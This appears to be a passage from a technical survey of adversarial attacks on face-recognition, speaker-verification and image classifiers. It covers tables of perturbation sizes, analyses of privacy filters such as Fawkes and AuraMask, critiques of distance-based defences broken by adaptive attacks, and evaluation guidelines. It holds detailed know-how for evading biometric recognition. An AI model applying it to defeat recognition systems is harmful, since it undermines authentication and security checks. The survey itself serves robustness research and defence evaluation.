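The l2 distances in the next table are the perturbation's length divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. A distance of 1 means that pixel values typically change by one brightness step. For an image of 112 by 112 pixels, a distance of 0.79 equals an ordinary l2 norm of 0.60 with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The results date from 2020 and 2021. CW stands for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and networks with names ending in "-IR" all use the IResNet50 architecture.

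| Network | Clean accuracy | Dodging: FGSM | Dodging: iterative | Dodging: CW | Impersonation: FGSM | Impersonation: iterative | Impersonation: CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 1.17 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| CosFace | 98.7% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
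| MobileFace | 99.5% | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| MobileNet | 99.4% | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.3% | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 1.12 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 99.2% | 1.06 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 1.53 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Softmax-IR | 99.6% | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
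| SphereFace-IR | 99.6% | 1.14 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| AM-IR | 99.2% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| CosFace-IR | 99.7% | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| ArcFace-IR | 99.7% | 1.28 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Carlini-Wagner's medians are 2% to 9% below those of the iterative attack. Adding momentum to the iterative attack made it slightly worse on every network. FGSM's medians are 14% to 94% above Carlini-Wagner's, and the error varies enough to change comparisons between networks. Under FGSM, ResNet50 looks 40% harder to dodge than ArcFace (1.53 against 1.09), but under Carlini-Wagner both have a median of 0.79.

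Yang and colleagues ran Carlini-Wagner only under the l2 norm because they said it is not good at l-infinity attacks. The 2016 results they cite don't really support this, since Carlini and Wagner's l-infinity attack beat iterative gradient sign in most comparisons. *AttackBench* later ranked it near the bottom, however. Under the l-infinity norm, the iterative attack's median perturbations were 1.06 to 1.78 brightness steps for dodging and 0.77 to 1.41 for impersonation. A tester who wants usable image files has to retest perturbations this small after rounding.

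In the table, Carlini-Wagner needed smaller perturbations for impersonation than for dodging on 14 of the 15 networks, all except FaceNet. This contradicts the common belief, repeated by Yang and colleagues, that impersonation is generally harder. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) explains that an attacker who accepts any wrong answer has more choices. That explanation doesn't apply to verification, where both attacks only have to move one distance across a threshold.

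The amount that distance has to change probably matters more. If the embeddings of two strangers are at right angles, their squared distance is 2. An impersonator then has to reduce it by only 0.38 to reach ResNet50's threshold of 1.618, compared with 0.84 to reach FaceNet's threshold of 1.159. This can't be the whole explanation, because AM-IR has the lowest threshold (1.083) and is still easier to attack by impersonation.

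### Architecture, loss function and accuracy

Yang and colleagues conclude that a network's architecture affects its robustness more than its training loss does. Their results support this for dodging but not for impersonation. Eight of the networks use CosFace's loss with different architectures, and the five "-IR" networks use one architecture with different losses.

| What varies | Dodging, CW | Largest compared with smallest | Impersonation, CW | Largest compared with smallest |
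| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | 0.59 to 0.85 | +44% | 0.39 to 0.55 | +41% |
| Loss | 0.70 to 0.85 | +21% | 0.49 to 0.71 | +45% |

Even the effect of the loss is uncertain. AM-IR and CosFace-IR have the same architecture, and Yang and colleagues give the same formula for both losses, yet CosFace-IR's dodging median is 15% higher. Training settings or chance can therefore produce differences almost as large as the whole spread between losses.

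Among the eight networks trained with CosFace's loss, the two largest, with more than 40 million parameters each, have the highest dodging medians. But size doesn't reliably predict robustness across losses. FaceNet, with 28 million parameters, is easier to dodge than MobileFace, with 1.2 million.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness either. ArcFace, MobileFace and ShuffleNetV1 all reach 99.5% on clean pairs, with dodging medians of 0.79, 0.71 and 0.62.

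### Nine defended face networks

Three of the defences alter the photograph before it reaches the network. One applies JPEG compression, one reduces the number of brightness levels, and one randomly resizes and pads the image. The other six use adversarial training with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. PGD-AT is the standard form, TRADES balances clean accuracy against robustness, and the remaining four combine adversarial training with a face-recognition loss.

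| Defence | Clean accuracy | Dodging, l2: iterative | Dodging, l2: CW | Impersonation, l2: CW | Dodging, l-infinity: iterative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 1.36 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 2.77 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 2.00 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 2.05 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 4.56 |
| PGD-AT | 91.3% | 2.37 | 2.06 | 2.14 | 10.34 |
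| TRADES | 91.0% | 2.70 | 2.38 | 2.51 | 10.59 |
| SphereFace-AT | 88.9% | 1.72 | 1.43 | 1.93 | 9.88 |
| AM-AT | 85.0% | 2.31 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 9.88 |
| CosFace-AT | 86.2% | 2.30 | 1.96 | 2.16 | 9.83 |
| ArcFace-AT | 87.7% | 2.16 | 1.86 | 2.35 | 9.89 |

JPEG compression looks much more protective under the iterative attack than under Carlini-Wagner. Its dodging median is 1.36 under the iterative attack, well above the 0.91 of the best undefended network, but only 0.75 under Carlini-Wagner, within the undefended range of 0.54 to 0.85. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from the iterative attack's failure to find small perturbations that existed. Compression rounds the image data, which can disrupt gradients, but the test doesn't show which feature of Carlini-Wagner got around this.

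Random resizing looks much stronger, but its figures are harder to trust. The gradient changes with each random draw, so an attack that averaged gradients over many draws would probably find smaller perturbations. However, the figures may also understate robustness, because a perturbation that succeeds on one draw may fail on the next.

Adversarial training gave the clearest gains. Under the l-infinity norm, dodging took a median of about 10 brightness steps instead of 1 to 2. The gain was smaller under the l2 norm, which the training had not used, with medians of 1.43 to 2.38 instead of 0.54 to 0.85. On these six networks, Carlini-Wagner's medians were 8% to 18% below the iterative attack's, a wider gap than on the undefended networks. The iterative attack beat Carlini-Wagner in only one of the 18 l2 comparisons on defended networks, an impersonation test with fewer brightness levels (0.73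 against 0.74).

Adversarially trained networks misclassify 8.7% to 15% of clean pairs, compared with 0.3% to 1.8% for undefended networks. This drop in accuracy is larger than it looks, because guessing already gets 50% of balanced pairs right.

### Small and large Carlini-Wagner runs in Face-Off

Gao and colleagues tested whether perturbations that Face-Off, the privacy tool, makes for one network also mislead another. They made perturbations for FaceNet and for a network trained with centre loss, which pulls each person's embeddings towards a learned centre. They used photographs of ten celebrities, giving 90 pairs of a real person and a target. In their main comparison, they made perturbations for one FaceNet and tried them on another with the same architecture and loss but different training photographs, so transfer should have been comparatively easy.

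| Setting | Small run | Large run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values of c | 8 | 15 |
| Steps per value | 100 | 800 |
| Total steps | 800 | 12,000 |

Adversarial examples from the large run transferred more often, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the extra steps. The large run also tried nearly twice as many values of c, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes. Even the large run had 13% of the 90,000 steps in Carlini's program.

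They also varied κ from 0 to 13. FaceNet's embeddings have length 1, so an image's distances to two people can differ by at most 2. A κ of 5 or more therefore requires a margin that no image can reach, and the attack keeps optimizing for a larger one. This would explain why the exact value of κ mattered so little.

Multiplying the finished perturbation by a factor α had a much larger effect. The next table shows how often Face++, a commercial service, still ranked the right person among its top three matches after a large run.

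| κ | α = 1.8 | α = 5.0 | α = 8.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 96% | 54% | 22% |
| 5 | 100% | 58% | 24% |
| 10 | 96% | 46% | 24% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that raising κ makes the attack more successful, but these figures show no consistent trend. A perturbation 8.2 times its original length is no longer a minimum-norm result, so such tests measure how well a privacy tool works rather than how close the nearest adversarial example is.

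PGD and Carlini-Wagner transferred about equally well, although Carlini-Wagner took 1.8 to 4.9 times as long to run with 100 steps. Results differed more between services than between attacks. For one pair of celebrities, Carlini-Wagner perturbations began to succeed at an l2 norm of about 4.5 on Amazon's service, 6 on Microsoft's and 12 on Face++. Those images date from August 2018, and they still misled all three services to varying degrees in August 2020. Yang and colleagues also tested Microsoft's service, using a momentum attack that hides patches around facial features during the attack. With an l-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels, it succeeded in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonations.

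Gao and colleagues also adversarially trained a FaceNet with centre loss on photographs of 50 people, using Carlini-Wagner images for half the training data. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 60.1% to 48.2% on VGGFace2 and from 52.6% to 38.0% on LFW. Accuracy on adversarial images made from VGGFace2 rose from 41.5% to 48.6%.

That last figure is slightly higher than the trained network's accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the adversarial images apparently did not reduce its accuracy. The images may have come from an attack on a different network, or from an attack too weak to test this one. An attack aimed directly at the trained network would probably have lowered its accuracy, so the gain of 7 points is weak evidence of robustness.

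### Speaker recognition

Many speaker-recognition systems turn a recording into an embedding called an x-vector. A neural network, trained to classify the speakers in its training data, computes features for short slices of sound and pools them over time into one vector. A verification system then compares the vectors of two recordings.

Villalba, Zhang and Dehak (2020), in *x-Vectors Meet Adversarial Attacks*, tested three x-vector networks with FGSM-type attacks and Carlini-Wagner. With white-box access, all three were highly vulnerable even at signal-to-noise ratios of 30 to 60 decibels (dB). The ratio compares the recording x with the perturbation δ:

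signal-to-noise ratio = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

At 30 dB, the perturbation's l2 norm is 3.2% of the recording's, and at 60 dB it is 0.1%. Attacks developed using smaller networks also misled a larger one that the attacker could not inspect.

*Adversarial attack and defense strategies for deep speaker recognition systems* reports that the strongest attacks reduced accuracy from 94% to 0% and that adversarial training with PGD was the best of the defences it compared.

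Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, tested defences that clean up the recording before speaker recognition. The best one added random noise and rebuilt the speech with a vocoder, a program that generates sound from a compact description. It raised average accuracy under attack from 52% to 93%. The 52% figure includes weak attacks. The defence raised accuracy by more than 90 percentage points against Carlini-Wagner and against iterative attacks with l-infinity budgets above 0.001, so undefended accuracy under those attacks must have been below 10%.

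Joshi and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which makes their results more convincing. The Carlini-Wagner result should still be interpreted with caution, because a minimum-norm attack with a small κ stops just past the decision boundary, where a little random noise can make it fail. A fixed-budget attack that pushes the input as far past the boundary as the budget allows is a harder test of a defence that adds noise.

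### Error rates that move the threshold

Speaker-verification researchers usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. Random guessing gives 50%. The rate is a convenient summary on clean recordings, but under attack it can hide a complete failure because the threshold is recalculated from the attacked scores.

Suppose a system accepts similarity scores above 0.5, and its clean scores are 0.8 for the right speaker and 0.2 for strangers. An attack lowers the right speaker's score to 0.45 and raises the strangers' to 0.4. The system rejects every legitimate user, yet the equal error rate is 0% because a threshold of 0.42 separates the two groups. RobFR avoids this problem by using fixed thresholds.

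*SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) reports equal error rates for five recent networks under FGSM and the black-box attack FakeBob. It gives the clean error rates separately for women and men.

| Network | No attack (women / men) | FGSM | FakeBob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WavLM-Base | 13.7% / 17.3% | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| WavLM-Base+ | 10.9% / 12.8% | 48.4% | 18.3% |
| ReDimNet | 1.5% / 1.8% | 37.6% | 10.8% |
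| ECAPA-TDNN | 3.7% / 4.4% | 52.6% | 62.4% |
| MFA-Conformer | 2.4% / 2.8% | 45.3% | 35.5% |

Baali and colleagues call MFA-Conformer the most robust, but ReDimNet has lower error rates under both attacks.

It is also unclear what these rates mean. Each attacked pair contains an altered and a clean recording of the same speaker, and Baali and colleagues describe the test as similar to their test for synthetic speech. In that test, the network should accept two real recordings of a speaker and reject a pair in which one is synthetic. If the same rule applies here, a network unaffected by the perturbation would score both kinds of pair similarly and have an equal error rate near 50%. The rates in the FGSM column could then result from a weak attack as easily as from a vulnerable network.

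*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection (2025)* uses PGD to attack four speaker verification networks. For each of 5,669 speakers, it builds one pair that the system should accept and one that it should reject. A second version of the attack targets three of the networks together and tests whether it transfers to the fourth.

### Face filters in 2026

Recent work on evading face recognition often drops the limit on perturbation size. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *AuraMask*, train a network to alter photographs so that they look like they have a popular Instagram filter applied but no longer match the person. The changes are plainly visible, so the results cannot be compared with RobFR's distances. The table shows how often three open face networks still matched an altered photograph to its original. Fawkes and LowKey are older privacy tools that try to keep their changes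 hard to see.

| Tool | ArcFace | VGGFace | FaceNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| LowKey | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| "Moon" filter, trained against ArcFace | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| "Moon" filter, trained against ArcFace and VGGFace | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

The filter trained against ArcFace alone had almost no effect on VGGFace, but the one trained against both networks reduced VGGFace's match rate to 7.7%. Testing with only the first filter would therefore overstate VGGFace's robustness. The second filter also reduced FaceNet's match rate to 9.6%, even though FaceNet was not used in training.

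The filter's training objective contains a mistake about thresholds. It minimises

|cosine similarity| − τ

where τ is the largest cosine distance that counts as a match, and Lagogiannis and colleagues treat a negative value as a sign of success. But cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. With τ = 0.6 and a similarity of 0.5, the objective is −0.1, while the distance is 0.5 and the system still accepts the match. Subtracting τ also leaves the gradient unchanged, so the objective doesn't stop at the threshold as the Carlini-Wagner margin does. The match rates in the table are unaffected, because they come from the verification rule itself.

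The filters protect less when both photographs in a pair have the same filter. The operator of a face-recognition service who knew which filter a person had used could therefore weaken the protection by applying it to the reference photograph before comparing the two.

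## Do distance-based losses and nearest-neighbour rules make classifiers robust?

Distance-based losses and nearest-neighbour rules have added little robustness to image classifiers by themselves. Several papers from 2018 to 2020 claimed large gains, but most of those gains disappeared under stronger attacks. The defences that kept much of their claimed accuracy also used adversarial training.

### The argument from separated clusters

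An attacker changes a label by moving an input across the decision boundary. If a network places each class in a tight cluster far from the others, the boundary can run through the empty space between clusters, so the attacker seems to have to move the input farther. Cui, Xi and colleagues (2019) based their classifier, *DunDi*, on this argument. They train an embedding network with the triplet loss, store 20 images of each class and give a new image the label of the class it most resembles. They report that DunDi correctly classified 94.4% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 88.9% on CIFAR-10.

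Observations of real attacks fit the argument. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao and colleagues plotted the embeddings of images before and after a PGD attack. In an undefended network, the attack moved images of trucks into the middle of the bird cluster. A loss that keeps each image near its own class and away from the others seems to oppose this movement.

Nearest-neighbour rules are also attractive because they base each decision on stored examples that a person can inspect, and because neighbours with different labels mark an input as suspicious.

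### What separation leaves out

Cui and colleagues define robustness as the size of the smallest input change that alters the label, but the triplet loss increases distances between embeddings. Even when a network places embeddings far apart, a small change to the input can still move an embedding a long way.

A network can have tighter and more widely separated clusters than another but be less robust on some inputs. Suppose each image is a single pixel, with values from 0 to 0.4 in class A and from 0.6 to 1 in class B. One network leaves the pixel unchanged, so the class centres are at 0.2 and 0.8 and the boundary is at 0.5. Another outputs 0 for pixels below 0.45 and 10 for pixels above 0.46, and rises linearly in between. Its clusters are single points, and the gap between them is 10 instead of 0.2, but its boundary is at a pixel value of 0.455. An attacker can therefore change the label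 of a pixel of 0.4 by adding 0.055, little more than half the 0.1 needed against the first network.

In general, if the embedding has to move a distance m before the label changes, and the network magnifies any change to the input by at most a factor L, then

‖δ‖ ≥ m / L

Separating the classes increases the margin m but doesn't limit the network's Lipschitz constant L. For example, multiplying every embedding by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10, and the smallest successful perturbation stays the same.

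For metrics that only apply a linear transformation to the input, Wang and colleagues give the exact distance for one anchor aₛ of the correct class and one anchor aₜ of a wrong class:

(Dₜ² − Dₛ²) / (2 · ‖M(aₛ − aₜ)‖)

The matrix M defines the metric, and Dₛ and Dₜ are the input's distances to the two anchors under that metric. The numerator measures separation and the denominator measures stretching. Suppose a two-feature input is at (0, 0), the correct anchor is at (1, 0) and the wrong anchor is at (3, 0.4). The table compares ordinary distance with a metric that multiplies the second feature by 10.

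| | Ordinary distance | Second feature multiplied by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance to the correct anchor | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance to the wrong anchor | 9.16 | 25 |
| Difference | 8.16 | 24 |
| Smallest successful perturbation | 2.0 | 0.30 |

The new metric separates the classes three times as well by squared distance, yet an attacker needs less than a sixth as much perturbation. Wang and colleagues found that, in practice too, the metrics existing algorithms learn for accuracy can be less robust than plain Euclidean distance.

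### Adding a triplet loss to adversarial training

Mao and colleagues combine the triplet loss with adversarial training. They attack each training image with PGD and use the attacked image as the triplet's reference. The positive is a clean image of the same class, and the negative is the nearest image of another class in the batch. They apply the triplet loss to the layer before the logits, and the network still chooses labels by its logits.

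The main results on CIFAR-10 use an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Carlini-Wagner column is probably PGD with the CW loss, since it reports accuracy at a fixed budget. Logit pairing is adversarial training that also makes the logits of a clean image and its attacked copy match.

| Training | No attack | Carlini-Wagner, 30 steps | PGD, 20 steps, 20 restarts |
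| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| Logit pairing | 89.8 | 47.6 | 46.0 |
| Triplet loss, random negatives | 81.0 | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Triplet loss, nearest negatives | 86.2 | 50.7 | 50.0 |

With random negatives, the triplet loss improves on plain adversarial training by 2.7 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but by only 0.3 under PGD with restarts. Random negatives are usually so far away that they already satisfy the margin.

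Mao and colleagues also tested attacks under norms they had not used in training, and report accuracy gains of up to 13.1 points. The largest gain was against DeepFool with only two steps. Under l2 PGD, the strongest l2 attack they ran, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 41.1%. Their ten-step l2 Carlini-Wagner attack was much weaker than PGD at the same budget, and accuracy against it rose from 50.0% to 53.5%.

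Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the triplet-loss network, and its accuracy fell from the claimed 50.0% to 47.4%. A standard adversarially trained network of the same architecture fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. The triplet loss therefore kept an advantage of 3.4 points, compared with 4.8 in the original tests, so most of its small improvement over adversarial training held up.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*, use a similar triplet, with the attacked image as the reference and its clean version as the positive. The negative is an image from the class the network mistook the attacked image for. Networks they trained against FGSM and related gradient attacks had almost no robustness to Carlini-Wagner, while those trained against Carlini-Wagner also had decent protection against FGSM. Li and colleagues conclude that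 Carlini-Wagner examples contain more information about the decision boundary.

There is another possible explanation. The Carlini-Wagner attack does not limit the size of the perturbation, so a well-run attack should eventually fool any network, and accuracy under it means little without the perturbation sizes. If Li and colleagues set no limit, near-zero accuracy is the normal result of a working attack. The higher accuracy of the networks trained against Carlini-Wagner would then mean that the attack often failed to find an adversarial example. Croce and Hein's re-tests do not include these networks.

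### Class centres placed far apart

Tianyu Pang and colleagues took the cluster argument further in 2020 with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. They fix one centre μ for each class before training, as far from the other centres as possible, and train the network g to map every image onto the centre of its class:

L = ½ ‖g(x) − μ_y‖²

where y is the correct class. The network then assigns a new image to the nearest centre. Pang and colleagues claimed an accuracy of 31.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, and 55.0% with it.

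Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) why the original attacks failed. Pang and colleagues used the negative distance to each centre as a logit and attacked the resulting cross-entropy. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. As with defensive distillation, the small probabilities rounded to zero and the attack got no useful gradient. Training produced these extreme logits by forming tight clusters far apart, so more successful training made the network harder to test.

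Dividing the logits by a constant, which had helped against distillation, only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to each wrong centre in turn:

minimise ‖g(x′) − μₜ‖², for every wrong class t

Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The attack is feature matching with a class centre as the target. It moves the embedding farther than is needed to change the label, but on this network the budget was more than large enough for that.

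Tramèr and colleagues leave it as an exercise whether PGD with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) margin would also work. Croce and Hein's results show that it does on the version without adversarial training. PGD with cross-entropy left an accuracy of about 86%, while PGD with the CW loss left between 0.5% and 1.9%, depending on the step size. Because the logits are negative distances, the CW loss on this network is the distance margin from the section on rewriting the attack.

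AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the version without adversarial training to 0.0% and that of the adversarially trained version to 43.5%. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone left the adversarially trained version at 57.1%, which would have appeared to confirm the claimed 55.0%.

Aamir Mustafa and colleagues proposed a related defence in 2019, in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. At several layers of the network, their loss pulls each image's features towards a learned centre for its class and away from the other centres. They claimed 32.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, but AutoAttack reduced it to 0.3%.

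Changing the step size made the attack on this network stronger, but changing the loss did not. PGD with steps of a tenth of the budget left 17.0% accuracy with cross-entropy and 18.3% with the CW loss, while steps of twice the budget left 4.4% with either. Croce and Hein suggest that defences of this sort distort the loss so badly that huge steps, which amount to a partly random search, work better than following the gradient closely. A tester who only replaced cross-entropy with the CW loss would still have overstated the network's robustness.

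### Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave these failures a common name in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence itself caused gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three types:

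- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients often arise when a defence feeds a network's output back into it many times, which makes it behave like an extremely deep network.

The Max-Mahalanobis network has shattered gradients, because its probabilities round to zero.

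Li and colleagues added their triplet loss to an existing defence of each type, although they acknowledge that other researchers had already broken this family of defences. One of the three was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of bits. Adding the triplet loss reduced its error rate under an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 from 20.9% to 13.4%. That would be 86.6% accuracy, while the best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests at 8/255 kept 59.5%. The budgets may differ, but a gap this large suggests that the attack was still failing.

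The remedy is an adaptive attack, which a tester designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and no restriction except the threat model. If the defence contains a non-differentiable step, the attack can run the real step to compute the output and substitute a similar smooth function to compute the gradient. For a step that rounds pixel values, the substitute can return the unrounded values. If the defence is randomised, the attack can average the gradient over many runs.

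An attack described as adaptive may still be too weak to test a defence properly. Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 defences, almost all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and weakened all of them. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, so they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated.

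One of the 13 defences, by Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami, also classifies by distance. It gives each class a codeword of zeros and ones, trains a separate network to predict each digit, and chooses the class with the nearest codeword. Verma and Swami reported an accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and almost 40% at a budget of 0.5. No real defence can achieve the second figure, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the classifier can then only guess.

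The cause was an unstable chain of sigmoids and logarithms. Tramèr and colleagues removed it and attacked the Carlini-Wagner margin, which brought accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 below 20%. They then targeted each wrong class separately, restarted each attack five times and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the classifier at any step, which brought accuracy below 5%.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

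Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed in 2018, changes the decision rule but not how the network is trained. The system stores the output of every layer for every training image. For a new image, it finds the 75 nearest training images at each layer and counts their labels.

It also calculates a credibility score, which is the fraction of held-out clean images whose neighbours disagree at least as much as the input image's do. If 40 of an image's neighbours belong to classes other than the winning one, and only 5% of the held-out images have that many or more, the credibility is 0.05. Papernot and McDaniel hoped to detect adversarial examples by their low scores.

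They tested the system with their own adaptive attack, the first-layer feature matching described earlier. Sitawarin and Wagner repeated this test on MNIST, where the system had a clean accuracy of 98.8%. At an l-infinity budget of 0.2, accuracy was 88.9% under feature matching and 17.4% under Sitawarin and Wagner's own attack, which targets the neighbours' votes. At a budget of 0.3, their attack reduced accuracy to zero. With l2 perturbations averaging about 3.4, accuracy was 50.0% under feature matching and 0.6% under their attack.

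The earlier attack relied on the assumption that an image resembling another class at the first layer will also resemble it at later layers. Sitawarin and Wagner show that an attack can succeed without this first-layer resemblance. In one example, after a successful attack, most of the image's neighbours at the first layer still belonged to the correct class, while almost all of those at the last layer belonged to the wrong one.

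Rejecting every image with a credibility score below 0.1 caught many of the adversarial examples, but 28% of those at a budget of 0.2 still passed. It also lowered clean accuracy to 91.2%, which is poor for MNIST. The attack was not designed to raise the credibility score, and one that was would probably get more examples through.

In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner tested deep k-nearest neighbours and two similar designs with their stronger attack. None was more robust than an adversarially trained network. Searches that began at the original image could get stuck, which they regard as a mild form of gradient obfuscation.

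### Why adversarial training makes the difference

The next table compares the CIFAR-10 claims with Croce and Hein's re-tests at 8/255. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Defence | Adversarial training | No attack | Claimed under attack | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training alone | yes | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| Triplet loss (Mao) | yes | 86.2 | 50.0 | 47.4 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centres (Pang) | yes | 80.9 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
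| Max-Mahalanobis centres (Pang) | no | 93.5 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Restricted hidden space (Mustafa) | not stated in the re-test | 89.2 | 32.3 | 0.3 |

Pang's two networks give the clearest comparison, since they share a loss and only one used adversarial training. They also differ in depth, but that is unlikely to explain the 43-point gap between them. The adversarially trained network performed about as well as the baseline, which used adversarial training alone. It is much smaller than the baseline, so the centre loss may still have helped a little.

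The bound m / L may explain the pattern. A distance loss on clean images can increase m, the distance between clusters, but it doesn't limit L, how much the network magnifies a change to the input. Adversarial training searches for the small change that harms the output most and trains the network to resist it, which limits the magnification in the directions an attacker would use. A triplet loss with an attacked image as its reference does the same, because it penalises the network when a small change to the input moves the embedding away from its class.

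Wang and colleagues control both quantities without adversarial training, by training a linear metric to increase a lower bound on the smallest successful perturbation. On six datasets, this reduced both the errors that attacks found and those that a proof could not rule out, without lowering clean accuracy compared with earlier metric-learning methods. However, their exact formula doesn't carry over to deep networks.

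Nearest-neighbour rules may have a more modest use in recovering some of the accuracy that robust networks lose on clean images. A robust network reacts little to small changes, so it struggles to separate images of different classes that look almost alike. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) relies on such a network for robustness and applies a nearest-neighbour rule to its features, which can draw a more detailed boundary around the stored examples.

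A network can also become too insensitive to changes in its input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh, 2022) studies images altered so that a human sees a different digit but the network still predicts the original one. Adding a triplet loss to FGSM training on MNIST raised accuracy under FGSM from 98.95% to 99.17%, but lowered accuracy on these altered digits from 85.7% to 82.5%. Another triplet term, trained on such digits, raised accuracy on them to 87.8%. FGSM was the only small-perturbation attack tested, so the accuracies above 98% are weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

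More recent distance-based defences still use adversarial training. Ke's 2025 voting ensemble and Kira and colleagues' 2026 place-recognition method both train on attacked images.

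## What must an evaluation show before a defence is called robust?

An evaluation should show that testers who knew how the defence works tried hard to break it and failed. Even then, the evaluation gives only an upper bound on robustness. A proof gives a lower bound, but the distances researchers can prove for embedding networks are usually much smaller than attack-based estimates.

Most of the steps below come from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, who wrote them mainly with classifiers in mind. Evaluating embedding networks requires a few additional steps.

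### State the threat model

A claim of robustness can be tested only under a threat model, which sets limits on the attacker. Without those limits, an attacker always succeeds, but the defender can always reply that the attack went too far.

For an embedding network, the threat model should specify whether the attacker can change the stored images as well as the query, whether the attacker knows the stored embeddings, and what counts as an error. Kira and colleagues test against an attacker who knows the network's weights and every stored embedding, can change only the query, and succeeds when no correct image ranks first.

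An evaluation must also state the pixel scale on which its budget is measured. Many programs divide each colour value by a standard deviation of about 0.23 before the image reaches the network. A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6 brightness steps out of 255 if it applies before this division, but only about 0.6 steps if it applies afterwards. Kira and colleagues set their budgets on the divided scale and report them in brightness steps.

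The evaluation should also include an attacker who knows the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that look at web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% against one who did. With added random noise, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker who didn't know about the noise and 12.1% against one who did.

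Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some information secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input meets both conditions. A fixed secret vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### Attack the rule that makes the decision

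The attack should run against the complete system, including any step that cleans up the image or rejects suspicious inputs. The attack's objective should use the same distance and anchors as the decision rule. The tester should use that rule, not the objective, to decide whether each attack succeeded.

Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with the Carlini-Wagner attack for the l2 norm and PGD for the l-infinity norm. They warn against relying on default settings, which suit ordinary networks but may fail against a new defence. Since DDN and other minimum-norm attacks now outperform Carlini-Wagner on classifiers, it makes sense to adapt one of them to embedding distances too.

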